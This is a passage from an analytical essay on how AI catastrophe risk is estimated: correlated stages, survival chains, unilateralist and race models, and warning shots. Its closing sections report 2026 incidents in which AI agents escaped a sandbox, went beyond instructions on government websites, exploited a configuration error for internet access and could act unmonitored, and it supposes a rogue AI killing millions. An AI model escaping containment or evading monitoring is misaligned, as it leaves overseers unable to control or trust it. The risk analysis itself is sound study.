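If the probabilities of two events are fixed, positive correlation between them raises the chance that both happen and lowers the chance that at least one happens by the same amount. Suppose each event has a 20 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance of both is 4 per cent and the chance of at least one is 36 per cent. If they always happen together, both chances are 20 per cent. In a step-by-step estimate, every stage must happen, so correlation between two such stages raises the estimate by up to 16 points. When either of two developers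 is enough to produce the outcome, correlation lowers the estimate by up to 16 points.

The philosopher Grossi (2025) shows in *What are the odds?* how links between stages can raise an estimate even for someone who claims to know nothing about them. He starts from four layers of protection: a scientific barrier to extremely powerful AI, a ban on research, alignment, and oversight that can detect and disable dangerous systems. If each has a 50 per cent chance of working after the earlier ones have failed, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

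But Grossi thinks the best way to oversee powerful AI will probably be to use AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. Suppose half of the chance that oversight works comes from such methods. If alignment has failed, these methods fail too, and the chance that oversight works falls from 50 per cent to 25. The probability of doom then rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or 9.4 per cent. Grossi also counts a successful ban on research as a cruder method of oversight, which will have failed by that point as well. If only a third of the original chance that oversight works is left, the probability of doom rises to 10.4 per cent. These figures depend on treating possibilities as equally likely when one has no information about them, a principle that Grossi calls controversial.

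A survey shows the same effect as the ratings by Carlsmith's reviewers. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates used 42 people's answers to questions based on Carlsmith's stages. Multiplying answers taken from a different, randomly chosen person for each stage gave an average risk of about 9.6 per cent, while multiplying each person's own answers gave about 17.3 per cent. Some people skipped questions, so correlated answers may not explain the whole gap. Carlsmith noted that his own attempt to sample from ranges of values for each premise also failed to capture some kinds of correlation.

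One hidden fact can both lower and raise the same estimate. In the worked example with ten developers, the total was 17 per cent when each developer's carelessness was independent, and 12.6 per cent when it depended on a shared cause, whether the world had strict regulation or a race. But a world that regulates strictly is probably also better at containing a failure. If a failure is decisive 30 per cent of the time under strict regulation and 70 per cent of the time in a race, the average is still 50 per cent, but the total rises to 14.7 per cent because carelessness and decisive failures now tend to occur in the same worlds. With 5 per cent under regulation and 95 per cent in a race, the total is 17.4 per cent, slightly higher than if nothing were correlated.

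## Estimates built from everything that must go right

Carlsmith lists what has to happen for AI to cause a catastrophe. Some pessimists instead list everything that has to go right for humanity to avoid one, and argue that all of it together is unlikely. Such an estimate is a survival chain. It multiplies probabilities as Carlsmith's does, but the product is the chance of survival, so every extra item raises the estimated risk.

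Pessimists who call AI catastrophe disjunctive, meaning that it could happen in any of several ways, are also describing a series of conditions for survival. If each failure would be fatal, people survive only by avoiding all of them. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that researchers learn how to align powerful AI in time and, if they do, a 50 per cent chance that every developer uses the method. The chance of survival is then 60% × 50% = 30%. There is a 40 per cent chance that researchers find no method in time and a 60% × 50% = 30% chance that they find one but some developer doesn't use it, so the chance of catastrophe is 70 per cent.

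### A chain with three conditions

Soares proposed a chain like this to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He said that the positive version of Carlsmith's argument did not answer his complaint about multiplying cautious numbers, because humanity still survives in that version if any one stage fails to come true. Someone who gives every stage a 50 per cent chance still gets the same 63 in 64 chance of survival as before. Soares wanted Carlsmith to compare a list of things that must all happen for a catastrophe with a list of things that must all happen for survival.

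In Soares's example of a list of what must go right, humanity reaches 2070 alive only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and the researchers' culture approaches alignment seriously and competently. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might assign these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, which multiply to a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Soares said the numbers weren't his own. The same moderate doubt that produces a small risk with Carlsmith's list produces a 77.5 per cent risk with this one.

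Carlsmith found the example helpful, but he thought the result depended mainly on whether humanity really needs all three things. It might survive with less than 20 years' warning, and a research community that was not very competent might still solve a pretty easy problem. The chance of survival therefore has two parts:

P(survival) = P(all three) × P(survival | all three) + P(at least one missing) × P(survival | at least one missing)

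If survival is certain when all three conditions hold and has a 30 per cent chance otherwise, the total chance of survival is 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46 per cent. That is about twice the 22.5 per cent chance that all three hold.

Carlsmith's numbers also conflict with the example. He gives a 35 per cent chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070. If nobody can, humanity is safe from them until then, however hard alignment is and however bad the research culture. Anyone who accepts his 35 per cent must therefore put survival to 2070 above 22.5 per cent. Soares put the chance that nobody can build them at only 15 per cent, so this objection doesn't apply to his own view.

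Carlsmith's list of stages and Soares's list of things that must go right can't both be strictly correct. If a catastrophe needs every one of Carlsmith's stages, humanity survives if any one of them is absent, even if the things on Soares's list haven't gone right. Deciding between the lists means asking, for each item on Soares's list, whether humanity could survive without it.

### What Soares thinks has to go right

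Soares, writing as So8res (2022), gave a much fuller list of conditions for survival a year later in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*. He believes that most possible outcomes are catastrophic and that survival is the narrow target, and he was answering people who thought he believed the reverse. He puts the chance that misaligned AI brings ruin within our lifetimes above 90 per cent. His conditions fall into three groups.

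| Group | What has to go right |
|---|---|
| The state of the world | Some way of using early AGI would prevent the world's destruction, and a leading organisation knows of it and accepts it. That organisation has enough time to build and align its system. Governments don't get in the way. |
| The technical work | People working on alignment have a central part in building AGI. They see every lethal problem far enough ahead, work productively, and can build on each other's results. They do much of this before they have an AGI to study, or the world holds off deploying a misaligned one for long enough. |
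| The organisations that reach AGI first | Their teams care about alignment in the right way. Managers can tell real solutions from fake ones, and staff notice warning signs. The teams don't split up or leak their technology or insights. |

The many-actors argument applies to the condition about time. Soares thinks this condition very likely means either that only one organisation can build AGI for several years, or that all the organisations able to build it are very cautious and friendly and avoid putting much pressure on one another. A rival could break the condition just by making the leader hurry, even if it deployed nothing dangerous.

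The alternative, universal caution, becomes less likely as the number of organisations grows. If five can build AGI and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of being cautious enough, there is a 33 per cent chance that all five are. The chance is higher if the same rules or fears restrain them all. The third group also affects these odds. A team that breaks up or leaks its technology may create another organisation able to build AGI, and a team that leaks its insights shortens its own lead. Soares contrasts having three years to work out alignment after reaching AGI with having six months.

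Soares calls the list a toy model and doesn't treat every item as necessary. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run team or poor coordination between countries. Humanity might also avoid the problem, for instance by learning to copy human brains in software before anyone builds AGI. He is pessimistic about the alternatives he knows of, and his estimate of the risk stays above 90 per cent after allowing for them. He leaves out deliberate misuse of AI because he thinks organisations able to meet all these conditions would probably be reasonable enough to manage it.

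He gives no probability for any item, so readers can't check how he got his figure from the list. The list has about fifteen conditions, depending on how one counts them. If each had an 86 per cent chance of being met, given that the earlier ones were, all fifteen would be met about 10 per cent of the time. So someone fairly hopeful about every item could still agree with his total, unless meeting some conditions made the rest much more likely.

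### Whether competence links the conditions

Soares anticipated this objection. He had warned others about the multiple-stage fallacy, and he accepted that multiplying the chances of his own conditions would make survival look too unlikely. He wrote that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent people and institutions are, so a world that solves one problem is more likely to solve the others. His estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he is "simply wrong about humanity's (future) competence", however many problems he adds.

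Suppose, for illustration, that survival requires meeting fifteen conditions and that humanity has a 5 per cent chance of handling AI competently. Competent handling would give it a 95 per cent chance of meeting each condition, compared with 60 per cent otherwise. The average chance of meeting a condition is about 62 per cent, and multiplying that figure across all fifteen gives a 0.07 per cent chance of survival. But a competent humanity would meet all fifteen 46 per cent of the time, so the true chance of survival is about 2.4 per cent, more than 30 times higher. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility of competence. If the chance of competence were 20 per cent instead of 5, the chance of survival would rise to about 9 per cent.

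Soares thinks the possibility is small. His main example is the US federal government's response to COVID-19, which he says included banning private tests, confiscating protective equipment that states had bought, and telling citizens not to use such equipment. He also thinks that most alignment research ignores the problems that would be lethal. He does not expect an AI accident to bring people to their senses, because he thinks a shock would more likely leave the world in some stranger state than convert it to his view.

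He suspects that other people are more hopeful because each of them knows only part of the problem. Technical researchers know that the technical work is going badly but imagine that policymakers are handling their part well, and policymakers make the same mistake about technical researchers. If he is right, people who estimate the conditions one at a time will set the probabilities too high for conditions outside their own field. He says his argument would fail if humanity quickly became much more competent about AGI than it seems to be about everything else.

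One critic in an online discussion of the post doubted the COVID-19 comparison. The critic expected the Department of Defense to deal with threats from AGI and thought it much more competent than the agencies that handled the pandemic, pointing to its apparent ability to get exports of chip-making equipment to China blocked. The critic also complained that Soares mostly states his beliefs and offers few mechanisms, pathways or counter-considerations. Readers can then judge the items only by how plausible they seem.

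The complaint is fair. Soares doesn't argue, for example, that a leading organisation needs years instead of months. But he presented the list as a rough explanation of why he is pessimistic, and Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who helped edit it, said in the comments that it was mainly for people who couldn't see why MIRI calls the risk disjunctive. The list serves that purpose well, but it is weak evidence for a risk above 90 per cent, because a reader who doubts an item will find little in the post to change their mind.

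A commenter called titotal pointed out a missing premise. Soares counts a failure of alignment as the end of humanity, but people might defeat an early rogue AI. If there were a 5 per cent chance that all the conditions were met, and a 20 per cent chance that people survived otherwise, the total chance of survival would be 5% + 95% × 20%, or 24 per cent. Bensinger replied that he thought the chance of surviving a failure was tiny, because early AGI would be far more capable than people. Soares therefore needs the premise that one failure is enough to end humanity, as much as people who count careless developers do.

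### Twenty-four sub-problems

A survival chain can also involve the multiple-stage fallacy, which makes the risk look too high. In an online dialogue between two invented characters, a pessimist argues that an AI that seems aligned while people can still correct it may behave differently once it is too powerful to correct. The pessimist says two dozen things might change in between. Even if developers foresaw three quarters of them, the argument goes, some of their remedies would fail at the first real test, and they would have no remedy for the changes they missed.

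The optimist suspects that dividing the problem into two dozen parts skews the estimate. Suppose the correct chance that everything goes right is 90 per cent, and somebody divides "everything" into 24 sub-problems. A person who gives each a 95 per cent chance of going right, and treats them as independent, gets 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the person would have to give each one about 99.6 per cent, which feels reckless.

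But the 24 sub-problems might all depend on one fact, such as whether what an AI learns in training carries over well to new situations. If so, one success would make the rest nearly certain, as with the jelly beans that were all one colour.

To show that this can happen, the optimist imagines somebody arguing that nobody could build software that makes pictures people like, because it would have to learn what hands and birds look like and which colours and compositions please people. Surely it wouldn't get all of that right at once. Yet such software exists. A commenter objected that developers didn't get it right at once either. The first image generators were very bad, developers improved them step by step, and a bad picture does no particular harm. So the example shows that one method can solve many sub-problems, but not that it will do so on the first attempt, which was the pessimist's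 worry.

Another commenter described how past success should affect the later estimates. A team that notices and repairs three problems in a row has shown that it can make repairs, but also that it failed to foresee all three, which is some reason to expect it to miss a fourth. A team that prevents small problems before they arise deserves more confidence about large ones. Someone building a survival chain therefore has to consider how developers met the earlier conditions as well as whether they met them.

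Soares's concession about competence answers part of this criticism, since he accepts that his conditions share a cause and that simply multiplying their probabilities gives too low a figure. He remains pessimistic because he expects humanity not to be competent enough. But if competence largely determines whether the conditions are met, a reader learns little from a longer list of them. Most of the disagreement is then about how likely humanity is to be competent, and a critic who puts that chance at 50 per cent instead of 5 will get a very different total from the same list.

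### Four ways humanity might survive

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) also reason from survival in *AI Survival Stories*, but any one item on their list is enough for humanity to survive. Grossi's four layers of protection come from this paper. It begins with a two-step argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either step fails, and the four layers, which the paper calls "survival stories", are the ways that can happen. The paper calls the scientific barrier a technical plateau and the ban on research a cultural plateau. Alignment requires only that powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity, and oversight is for systems whose goals would lead them to do so.

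Any one of the four survival stories is enough on its own, whereas every condition in Soares's chain has to hold. Adding another survival story therefore lowers the estimated risk. An estimate that starts from survival can list either alternatives or joint requirements, and the arithmetic depends on which it lists.

Destruction requires all four stories to fail. Cappelen and colleagues calculate the probability of destruction that follows from several imaginary people's estimates. In the table, each story's figure is its chance of succeeding if the stories to its left have failed.

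| Imaginary estimator | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's estimated chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper states this as a difference in the chance of survival, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist, who gives each story a 5 to 25 per cent chance. It puts this person's risk between roughly 24 and 81 per cent, but the lower figure should be 32, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316.

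The philosophers conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%", without choosing one of these totals. It is hard to go lower. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80 per cent chance of saving humanity still leaves a 20 per cent chance that extremely powerful AI will exist. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, this person must be more than 75 per cent confident that alignment or oversight will then succeed. The philosophers think that the difficulties facing each story make the strong optimist's figures unreasonable.

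Their standard of survival is demanding in one respect, because humanity has to last a few thousand years. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures, but not a world in which AI governs and people remain fairly free. Carlsmith considers only the period up to 2070 and counts a permanent loss of human power over the world as a failure. The two sets of numbers therefore estimate different things, and the paper's longer period explains much of its pessimism.

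Surviving through oversight for thousands of years also requires a chain of successes, because oversight has to work for every dangerous system in every period. Small risks add up unless they are perfectly correlated. With an independent 0.1 per cent risk each year, humanity has a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 5 per cent chance of lasting 3,000. The philosophers expect the danger to continue even after success, because researchers who had perfectly safe systems would go on to build more powerful ones and might accept slightly less control in exchange for much more power.

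The other stories have similar requirements. A ban has to hold for thousands of years, even though each developer gains by continuing and spreads the risk over everyone else. Alignment has to hold in the developers' next project too. If some AI systems had no interest in humanity and left the Earth, the philosophers expect companies to go back to work on systems they could exploit. So although any one of the four stories can save humanity, three of them depend on many people repeatedly making the right choice.

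### How the four stories depend on each other

Cappelen and colleagues argue that each story faces its own challenges, which are "structurally independent" of the challenges to the others. But their formula doesn't need that claim, because each figure is conditional on the failure of the earlier stories. A careful estimator who thinks failed alignment makes oversight harder will already have lowered the figure for oversight.

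They also admit that the difficulties with alignment and oversight overlap. Any safety measure that relies on fallible people or equipment is a weak point for both, and an AI that competes with people for resources is harder both to align and to control. The believer in alignment nevertheless gives oversight a 40 per cent chance after alignment has failed. That may be reasonable, but the table doesn't show what this person would have given it otherwise. Grossi's recalculation, which raised 6.25 per cent to 9.4 or 10.4, shows how easily an estimator can allow too little for the overlap.

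Grossi describes another kind of dependence, in which attempting one story makes a later one less likely to succeed. Suppose an accident leads governments to try to ban AI research. Funding dries up, but powerful AI still arrives, more slowly and mostly through AI systems improving themselves. Oversight is then less likely to succeed, because people understand the technology less well than if research had continued and their methods of control are out of date. He compares this to nuclear power, where he suggests that the reaction to accidents may have delayed safer reactors. The formula can account for this if the estimate for oversight reflects the effects of the attempted ban, but most people would find it hard to notice that they need to make this adjustment.

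### Ways to survive that are missing from the list

A list of survival stories may be incomplete, which would make the estimated risk too high. *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe* (Dung, 2025) gives an example in which many superhuman AI systems exist, all misaligned, but none can take over because the others would stop it. This isn't oversight in any ordinary sense, because nobody has detected and disabled the systems. In such a world, an extra developer might even make people safer.

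Dung concludes from this that, in general, listing ways to survive tends to overestimate the risk, while listing ways to be destroyed, as Carlsmith does, tends to underestimate it. The first method therefore gives an upper bound and the second a lower bound, and Dung recommends using both. If a person's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates is wrong. For example, somebody who accepted Carlsmith's 5.1 per cent could hardly also accept the strong optimist's 0.01 per cent, even allowing for the different definitions and periods.

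These are bounds only if the figures for the listed items are right. A survival chain like Soares's doesn't fit neatly into either group. His estimate of the risk is too high if he has overlooked a way to survive without meeting his conditions, but it may be too low if he has overlooked another condition.

Cappelen and colleagues suggest, as a possible refinement, adding a fifth item for all the survival stories nobody has thought of. Grossi shows how arbitrary the result would be. Giving this item a 50 per cent chance halves the moderate optimist's risk, from 6.25 to 3.1 per cent. If the item contained four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance, the risk would fall to 0.39 per cent. Dung adds that people can't sensibly estimate the chance of scenarios they have never considered, so a catch-all item doesn't solve the problem.

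In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound, and they are happy to include Dung's example as a fifth story. But they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare their list to a host's list of reasons a friend might miss a party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter. The host may not have thought of every reason, but in practice the list covers most of them.

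The comparison makes the list look more reliable than it is. Hosts have seen many guests stay away and know the usual reasons, but nobody has seen whether a civilisation survives the arrival of extremely powerful AI. Still, the four stories are very broad, and Dung's example is close enough to oversight that the authors had classed it as oversight. A survival story that resembled none of the four would be harder to find, and would be better evidence that their estimate is much too high.

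## Whether at least one developer would go ahead

Soares's list of what has to go right includes the condition that, if several organisations can build AGI, all of them are cautious. The "A careless builder" premise of the many-actors argument is the forecast that at least one will deploy a dangerous system without enough care. Good behaviour by most companies is little evidence against this forecast, which is about the least careful one. The forecast could still be wrong if every company held back, whether because the same accident frightened them all, governments stopped them, or none of them expected to profit from going ahead.

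### How one optimist decides for everyone

When any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody, somebody will take it more often than is good for the group. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, and illustrate it with the spread of rabbits in Australia. Before 1859 the country had virtually no wild rabbits, though many people could have introduced them. That year Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England, expecting little harm and some hunting. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

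Their model doesn't need anyone to be greedy. Each person wants what is best for everyone, and goes ahead only if he thinks the step would do more good than harm. But he estimates its value with some error, which may be too high or too low, and which is independent of other people's errors. The chance that he mistakes a harmful step for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V)

Here V is the true value of the step, which is negative if the step is harmful, and F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. If the errors follow a bell curve and the harm equals one standard deviation of the errors, p is 15.9 per cent. The at-least-one formula then gives a chance of about 50 per cent that somebody in a group of four goes ahead.

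| People able to act | Harm equal to 1 typical error | Harm equal to 2 | Harm equal to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% | 2.7% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 90% | 13% |

At least one of twenty people will almost certainly go ahead by mistake if the step is mildly harmful, but this is unlikely if the step is plainly terrible. So the model supports the careless-builder premise only if people's errors about AI are large compared with the harm. They probably are, because superforecasters have put the risk of an AI catastrophe at around 1 per cent and researchers at MIRI have put it above 90 per cent, so some well-informed people must be wrong by a wide margin.

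Developers also differ from the altruists in the model, because whoever builds the system collects the profit but shares the danger with everyone else. If the profit is worth as much to the builder as one typical error, each column of the table takes the values of the column to its left. With twenty developers and a harm of 2, the profit would raise the chance that at least one of them builds from 37 to 97 per cent.

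Developers who read the same research and hire from the same small group of people are likely to make the same errors, which lowers the chance that at least one goes ahead.

### Whether people who know about the curse escape it

The mathematics comes from the winner's curse in auctions, and *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) also begins there. Experienced bidders bid less than they think the item is worth, to allow for the risk of overpaying. Bostrom and colleagues show that altruists can do something similar without consulting each other. Each one asks what he should believe if his estimate were the highest in the group, because his decision matters only in that case.

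They calculate how cautious each person should be when steps are as likely to be good as bad, and errors in estimating a step's value are about as large as the differences between steps. A person acting alone should go ahead if his estimate is above zero. If two people could each take the step, each should go ahead only if his estimate is above 0.54 times the typical error. With four people, the estimate should be larger than the typical error.

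If all four follow this advice, the chance that somebody takes a step with a harm of 1 falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the chance that somebody takes an equally beneficial step falls only from 99.9 to 94 per cent. But if one of the four ignores the advice and acts on any estimate above zero, the chance of the harmful step rises to 21 per cent.

The post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects that people discuss the unilateralist's curse as if it applied to everyone, however rational they are. The mathematics supports this objection, but it matters less for AI than it seems to, because the premise that at least one developer would go ahead is about the developers most likely to ignore advice on avoiding the curse.

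Critics also dispute whether holding back is good advice. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and his co-authors concede that the historical record doesn't support their principle, which asks people in this position to act alone less often. This objection is about what people ought to do, so someone who thinks that lone actors have mostly done good can still agree that there has usually been a lone actor.

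One of the paper's historical cases comes closer to the arguments about AI. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium atoms could start a chain reaction and cause an enormous explosion. He vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

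Rotblat went ahead because he thought somebody else would. The model of the unilateralist's curse leaves out this motive because it assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and care which of them wins. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2 therefore beats a more capable team with 0.9 and 0.7, by 0.4 to 0.2.

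The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team values a rival's success as much as its own if e is 0, and considers it as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own safety level alone. Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the cut gains it εse/µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n, so it costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

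s = µ / (e × n)

If this is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. When µ and e both equal 1, each team in a two-team race chooses a safety level of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, each chooses 1/5, and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

The table gives the chance of disaster when enmity is at its maximum of 1. A higher µ means that capability matters more to winning, and cutting corners matters less.

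| What each team knows | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In the model, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities, which surprised its creators. If every team knows every capability, the best team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 per cent chance of causing a disaster. It would have less reason to hurry if it didn't know that a rival was close behind.

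Extra teams almost always add to the danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. If e is 0.5 and µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because nobody knows the real values of µ and e. In the model, the teams are identical, can't make agreements, and can always make their systems completely safe by going more slowly. If nobody knows how to align a powerful system, no developer has that option.

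The race model supports the careless-builder premise for a different reason from the curse. In the model, competition raises the risk by making every team less careful, including the leader. Extra teams don't add chances of failure, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. An estimator who judged the leading company's care as if it had no rivals would therefore underestimate the risk, even if no rival ever deployed anything.

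*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a careless team may build superintelligence before a careful one, because the careful team has to solve two problems, how to build it and how to align it, while the careless team has to solve only the first. As a precedent, McAleese points out that people built the hydrogen bomb in the 1950s and still can't use controlled nuclear fusion to generate electricity.

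### What a frightening accident would change

Neither model includes warning shots, the AI safety term for accidents that frighten people into changing course. Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about them in 2021, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

Soares called COVID-19 a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics. He offered to bet that the world would not respond by conclusively stopping gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a virus in ways that can make it more dangerous. He thought this research had doubtful benefits, huge risks and only a handful of academics to defend it. He thought AI would be much harder to stop because it has visible benefits and makes companies enormous amounts of money. He expected AI's defenders to say that a system had only gone wrong because it was too stupid.

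Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling, but he thought the reactions to the much smaller accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island were instructive too. He added that some kinds of incompetence might help, since people are suspicious of new and strange technology and have overreacted to small incidents involving nuclear power and self-driving cars.

He also described an accident he thought would be enough. A rogue AI crashes the financial system and tries to kill everybody with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before others regain control, perhaps by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He could readily imagine this leading to research bans, and to countries threatening to bomb others that built large enough computing clusters. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but he didn't expect there to be an AI that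 could do that much damage but no more.

The nuclear power and gain-of-function examples both fit the careless-builder premise, which predicts that an accident will restrain many people but leave some free to continue. The retreat from nuclear power after Chernobyl was only partial, and Soares complains that gain-of-function research wouldn't stop *worldwide*. Only Carlsmith's 50-million-death example includes something that would stop the remaining few, namely the threat of force.

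The same difficulty affects the 60 per cent chance that Bentham's Bulldog gives to a shutdown after near-misses, because such a shutdown requires both a warning and a worldwide response. If there is an 80 per cent chance of a sufficient warning, the response must then have a 75 per cent chance of succeeding to reach 60 per cent overall. If Soares is right that severe but survivable accidents are rare, and the chance of one is only 10 per cent, the chance of a shutdown at this stage can't be above 10 per cent, even if a ban is certain to follow an accident.

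The blogger can avoid that limit by counting smaller warnings, such as a first murder by an AI, but these are less likely to make governments act. Harms says that some AIs are already knowingly involved in crime, such as cryptocurrency scams, and he doubts that the blogger would count those. He also accuses the blogger of inconsistency, because the argument requires that somebody has built a real superintelligence by this stage, but that it is still weak enough for people to catch it and shut it down.

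Harms accepts that there will probably be a period when AI is frightening and not yet able to take over. He is already frightened enough to want a halt, but he doubts that enough other people will feel the same way in time.

If governments responded by closing private projects and racing each other with their own, as Harms expects, the race model suggests that the risk would fall only a little. In the version where no team knows its own or any other team's capability and µ is 1, five companies with an enmity of 0.5 have a 60 per cent chance of disaster, and two hostile states with an enmity of 1 have a 50 per cent chance. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 would take every precaution, so the hostility between states cancels most of the benefit of having fewer teams. However, the model leaves out agreements, which two governments could make more easily than five companies and their investors.

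### The pauses of 2026

In 2021, people could only speculate about what effect a warning would have. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI had several incidents with its own AI agents and twice stopped training its most advanced models.

OpenAI's first training pause followed a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in the Norwegian engineering magazine Teknisk Ukeblad. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test it, and that OpenAI had moved resources from frontier training to safety. OpenAI paused again in September, its second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

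Reports differ about what caused the second pause. Teknisk Ukeblad connects it to agents that had gone beyond their instructions on American government websites during the summer. In one case they found digital keys to data held by the Department of Education, but they retrieved only public information. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that a research model had used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. It repaired the flaws they found, cut off internet access, and resumed training on 1 October.

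This is some evidence against Soares's prediction that even a serious warning probably wouldn't noticeably reduce the momentum behind AI research. These incidents were much smaller than the disasters he and Carlsmith had discussed, yet one of the world's leading developers stopped its most important work because of them.

The restraint was limited, though. The second pause lasted less than a month, and it was OpenAI's own decision, which bound nobody else. The company told reporters that it expects to need more pauses as the technology develops, so it is planning to stop and restart, whereas Bentham's Bulldog's fourth stage requires a lasting worldwide halt.

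The incidents also give reason to doubt that even well-known developers take enough care. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI said it had since repaired the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The evaluators had not verified the repairs.

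Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slower pace. The race model gives one possible reason why they don't slow down. Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and both teams choose the equilibrium safety level of 1/2. Each team then has a one in four chance of building a successful AI itself.

If both teams moved to complete safety, each would have a one in two chance of success. But a team that did so alone would win only one race in eight, so its chance of success would fall by half. The chance of disaster would fall only from 50 to 44 per cent, because the less careful team would usually win. In this model, a company can want everyone to slow down and still have good reason not to do so alone.

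### What one company's pause reveals about the others

A pause by one developer is weak evidence about what the least careful developer will do, and the strength of that evidence depends on why the first one paused. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 25 per cent chance of being careless. The chance that at least one is careless is 94 per cent. If one of them turns out to be careful, the chance that at least one of the other nine is careless is still 92 per cent.

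The evidence is stronger if the developers' behaviour has a shared cause. In the earlier example, where the world has either strict regulation or an open race, the chance that at least one of ten developers is careless is 70 per cent. Observing one careful developer raises the probability of strict regulation from 50 to 63 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the others is careless falls to 60 per cent. This improvement is modest, and it depends on treating a single pause as proof of care.

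OpenAI's pauses probably reflect its own circumstances more than any shared cause. The company had just had the accidents, and its agents' activity was attracting attention from the press and politicians. A developer without those pressures might have carried on.

Developers' records are also hard to compare, because incidents become public when somebody looks for them. OpenAI was reviewing its models' activity broadly, and two outside groups had examined its systems. A company that never checks what its agents are doing will have fewer incidents to report, so a short list of known incidents can mean that a company is very careful or that it isn't checking.

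A pause can help people outside the company that pauses. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a data-compression tool used by many popular web programs, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions, which protect people with no connection to OpenAI, including those a careless developer's agents might attack. Anything a company learns about alignment during a pause could spread in the same way if the company publishes the results and others choose to use them.

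### How long a leader's restraint lasts

If only the leading developer stops, more dangerous systems are delayed by the length of its pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter. A leader that is a year ahead and stops for a month delays them by a month. If it stops for three years, it delays them by only a year, because the next developer then builds them.

The size of the lead therefore matters as much as the leader's willingness to stop. If the followers are six months behind, one of the figures Yudkowsky has used, even a leader that stops for good can delay development by only six months.

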